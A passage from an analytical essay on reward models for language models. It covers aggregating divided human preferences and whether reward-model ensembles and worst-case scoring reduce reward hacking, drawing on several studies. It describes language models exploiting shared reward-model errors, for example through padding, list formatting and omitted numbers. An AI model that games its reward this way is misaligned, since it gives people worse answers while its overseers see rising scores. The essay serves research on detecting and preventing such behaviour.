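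The ranking also depends on which answers the developer samples. In another of their examples, raising one answer's share of the sample from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two, and more data would not correct this. Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they modelled a survey of 5,101 Americans about buying electric cars. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although each political group ranked it second or third, and a modest change in the sampling of alternatives moved a different option into first place.

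One argument is that a system which must serve everyone should maximise the average score across people. But developers cannot learn that average from anonymous votes. Suppose 60 per cent of raters slightly prefer A, 40 per cent strongly prefer B, and everyone votes for their preferred answer. The votes would be the same if the 60 per cent strongly preferred A. Developers can partly correct for this if they know which votes came from the same rater.

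Even with full information about the raters, averaging their scores relies on a questionable comparison of how strong different people's preferences are. In the Bradley-Terry model, a four-point lead means only that a group chooses more consistently than it would with a one-point lead. A careful rater with a mild preference could have the same scores as a distracted rater with a strong one. As with Harsanyi's theorem, someone has to decide how much weight to give each person's scale.

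### Several models that vote like the population

Halpern and colleagues propose keeping the disagreement instead of averaging it away. They train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it. They measure the error as the average of

(weight of the models that prefer A − share of people who prefer A)²

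In the easy case of the three raters, three reward models, each with one rater's ranking and a weight of one third, reproduce every two-to-one split exactly, although no single score can even agree with all three majorities.

A developer does not need one model per person. If we drew k people at random and built a reward model for each, the expected error would be at most 1/(4k), as in an opinion poll, so 25 models would keep it to 0.01 or less. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for any population, a number of models proportional to the inverse of the allowed error is enough. Some populations need far fewer, and a population whose members always agreed would need only one. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable even for a single prompt, assuming P ≠ NP.

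In practice they train the models one at a time, each on the errors that the earlier ones left. They trained eight models based on Llama-3-8B for each of four datasets, one of which used scores from other models instead of human ratings. On new prompts, two to four models often beat the best score a single model could get by always choosing the majority's preferred answer, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The models also ranked answers quite differently from one another.

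The benchmark is weak because it counts a single model as voting entirely for one answer. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model also estimates what share of raters will prefer each answer. In the three-rater case, always giving the majority's answer all the weight has an error of 1/9, while predicting an even split has an error of only 1/36. The experiments show that a few models can represent a divided population, but they don't show that a single model's probabilities would represent it worse.

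The individual reward models also may not match any actual rater's preferences. If half the raters prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, the people who prefer A may or may not be the same people who prefer C. We can't tell from anonymous votes, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit the same vote shares.

This matters if a developer wants to use the models to veto plans. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, choosing the model that suits a given user, or sampling from the models in proportion to their weights. They also prove that a developer can remove models with extreme views without losing much calibration. Removing them makes sense when a system samples its answers, since an extreme model might produce something most people would reject. But in a veto ensemble, the removed model might have been the only one to give a dangerous plan a low score.

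Social choice theory offers a way to give minorities an explicit veto. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, study how to choose a statement that a divided group can accept. Under their rule, 30 per cent of the group can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70 per cent of the possible statements to it. If a language model writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority, even a minority of 5 per cent can block the insult if they all prefer the other 99. A group's power to block depends on its size and on the pool of alternatives, so a single objector in a large population can block almost nothing.

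### Worst-case scoring

Reward-model ensembles are instead meant to reduce "reward hacking", in which a language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model. Its scores keep rising while its answers stop improving or get worse. The members of an ensemble are all trained to predict the same preferences, and developers hope that when one member wrongly gives an answer a high score, another will not.

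Measuring this with human raters is expensive, so in 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published an experiment that replaced them with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, and later scores the language model's answers. As the language model optimises a smaller model's score, the gold score rises at first and then falls.

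Coste and colleagues used this design to test ensembles of five reward models. The members started from the same pretrained model, learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the members between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They compared three ways of combining the members' scores: the average, the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the members, and the lowest score.

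Coste and colleagues' case for using the lowest score is close to the argument for vetoes. Suppose that for every answer, at least one member of the ensemble does not overestimate the true score. The lowest score is then never above the true one, so an answer whose lowest score is 6 must be worth at least 6. The true score can still fall during optimisation, though never below the lowest score, so their claim that optimisation will not result in overoptimization under this condition is slightly too strong. For example, if one answer is worth 10 but has a lowest score of 3, and another is worth 5 but has a lowest score of 4, the system will pick the second.

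With best-of-n sampling from as many as 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent over a single reward model, and by about 75 per cent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Using the lowest score or the penalised average caused no visible overoptimization, but using the plain average did when the labels were noisy. When the experimenters trained the language model instead, the lowest score and the penalised average reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably worsened its results.

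Others have since looked for ensembles that need less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced overoptimisation with one network that had three output heads, again using a larger reward model to stand in for the true reward. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several further variants, including one that averages the parameters of several reward models into a single model, which leaves no separate member to give a low score.

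### Errors that all the members share

Coste and colleagues tested their ensembles only with a gold model's labels and random noise. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human judgements for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, using different random seeds and samples of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

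On familiar data the 25 were almost equally accurate. On new answers they diverged, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. Two such models picked different winners from 16 candidate answers more than half the time in both the summarising and the dialogue task. This is the kind of variety an ensemble needs, and it helped. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, a larger reward model preferred the selected answer to one from the original language model at these rates:

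| What selected the answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90% |

These ensembles averaged their members' scores. Taking the lowest score did worse overall, contrary to what Coste and colleagues' results suggest. Taking the lowest score also makes sense only if the members' scores share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not fix. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to the training objective to keep their members' scores comparable.

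Eisenstein and colleagues then found five flaws in the outputs that every member of the ensemble rewarded. In the dialogue task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8 per cent in the human data to roughly 50 per cent. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors. The ensembles of differently pretrained models did not prevent any of this. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that once training pushes outputs far from the human data, all the members extrapolate in the same mistaken way.

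Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much such overlap weakens an average. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones and 20 are worth 1.9. No number of judges would be worth more than two.

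They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If five judges all give an answer 8, it may be worth 8, or it may be worth 5 and all five may have overrated it by 3. Disagreement reveals only the errors that judges do not share, so Coste and colleagues' penalty for disagreement cannot correct an overrating that every ensemble member shares.

### Larger models and different families

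*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a proxy reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close on average across the original model's answers, and uses this to explain why averaging reward models helps. A proxy that is close on average can still have large errors on rare answers, and strong optimisation may favour those answers.

A harder test uses judges with different training histories, which may catch each other's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school maths problems and rewarded it with the average verdict of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training, the average verdict kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. This is stronger evidence than a comparison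 with a gold model, because maths problems have known answers. However, one of the four judges was the model being trained, so the panel was less independent than its four families suggest.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of Coste and colleagues'. They trained single reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The improvement in the gold score was roughly proportional to

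√(min(log M, K))

Here M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the language model is allowed to drift from the original. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation does not help and may do harm. More data raises this limit very slowly. Ignoring constants, getting twice the improvement that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues did not test ensembles, but in their theoretical model the limit holds however a developer uses the comparisons, so training five reward models on the same data would not raise it. They assume that the quality of one answer is no guide to the quality of another. Real reward models do generalise to similar answers, so the limit may be less strict in practice.

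### From low scores to vetoes

The coverage condition holds if, for each plan the person would veto, at least one model would veto it too. None of these experiments measured that. Most of them combined the members' scores, which lets a majority outvote an objector. The lowest-score rule doesn't give members a veto either, because it always picks some answer, even when all of them are bad. A developer could add a veto by refusing every answer that any member scores below, say, 4. Every answer truly worth less than 4 would then be refused if, for each answer, at least one member didn't overestimate it. Coverage is a weaker condition, because every member may overrate such an answer as long as one still scores it below 4.

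Eisenstein and colleagues' results are still a warning that an ensemble may not catch every fault. If every member rewards a fault, no threshold will lead any of them to reject it. But the faults in these experiments were lists, padding and missing numbers, which few people would veto. An ensemble whose members all favour long summaries might still include one that gives a dangerous medical instruction a low score, and the experiments don't estimate how often that would happen.

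The maths experiment also gives weaker evidence about vetoes than about averages, because the average verdict can rise while one judge's verdict becomes more negative, provided the others' approval grows faster. We would need each judge's verdicts on wrong solutions to tell whether all four had been fooled.

Correlations between pairs of models can't replace that count, because they don't determine how often all the models fail together, as work cited by Afrin and Shihab shows. Suppose three models each miss half of all bad answers, and any two of them both miss a quarter. All three might miss the same quarter, in which case coverage fails, or there might be no bad answer that all three miss, in which case coverage holds. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

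A gold model used as the truth may also share an error with the ensemble, in which case an answer that exploits the error counts as a success. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this. Their main judge was trained on the same data as the ensembles, and a second judge that was not trained on those data detected more reward hacking. Afrin and Shihab show that the opposite mistake is also possible, because independent noise in a gold model looks exactly like an error shared by all the ensemble's members. They recommend using two standards whose errors have different causes, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

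*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against every proxy that stays sufficiently correlated with the true reward, rather than against a short list. This set could include proxies that penalize behavior no trained reward model would penalize. The designer still has to decide how strong the correlation must be. If the true reward is less closely correlated with the proxy than she assumed, it falls outside the set, and the set may also lack the penalty she needed.
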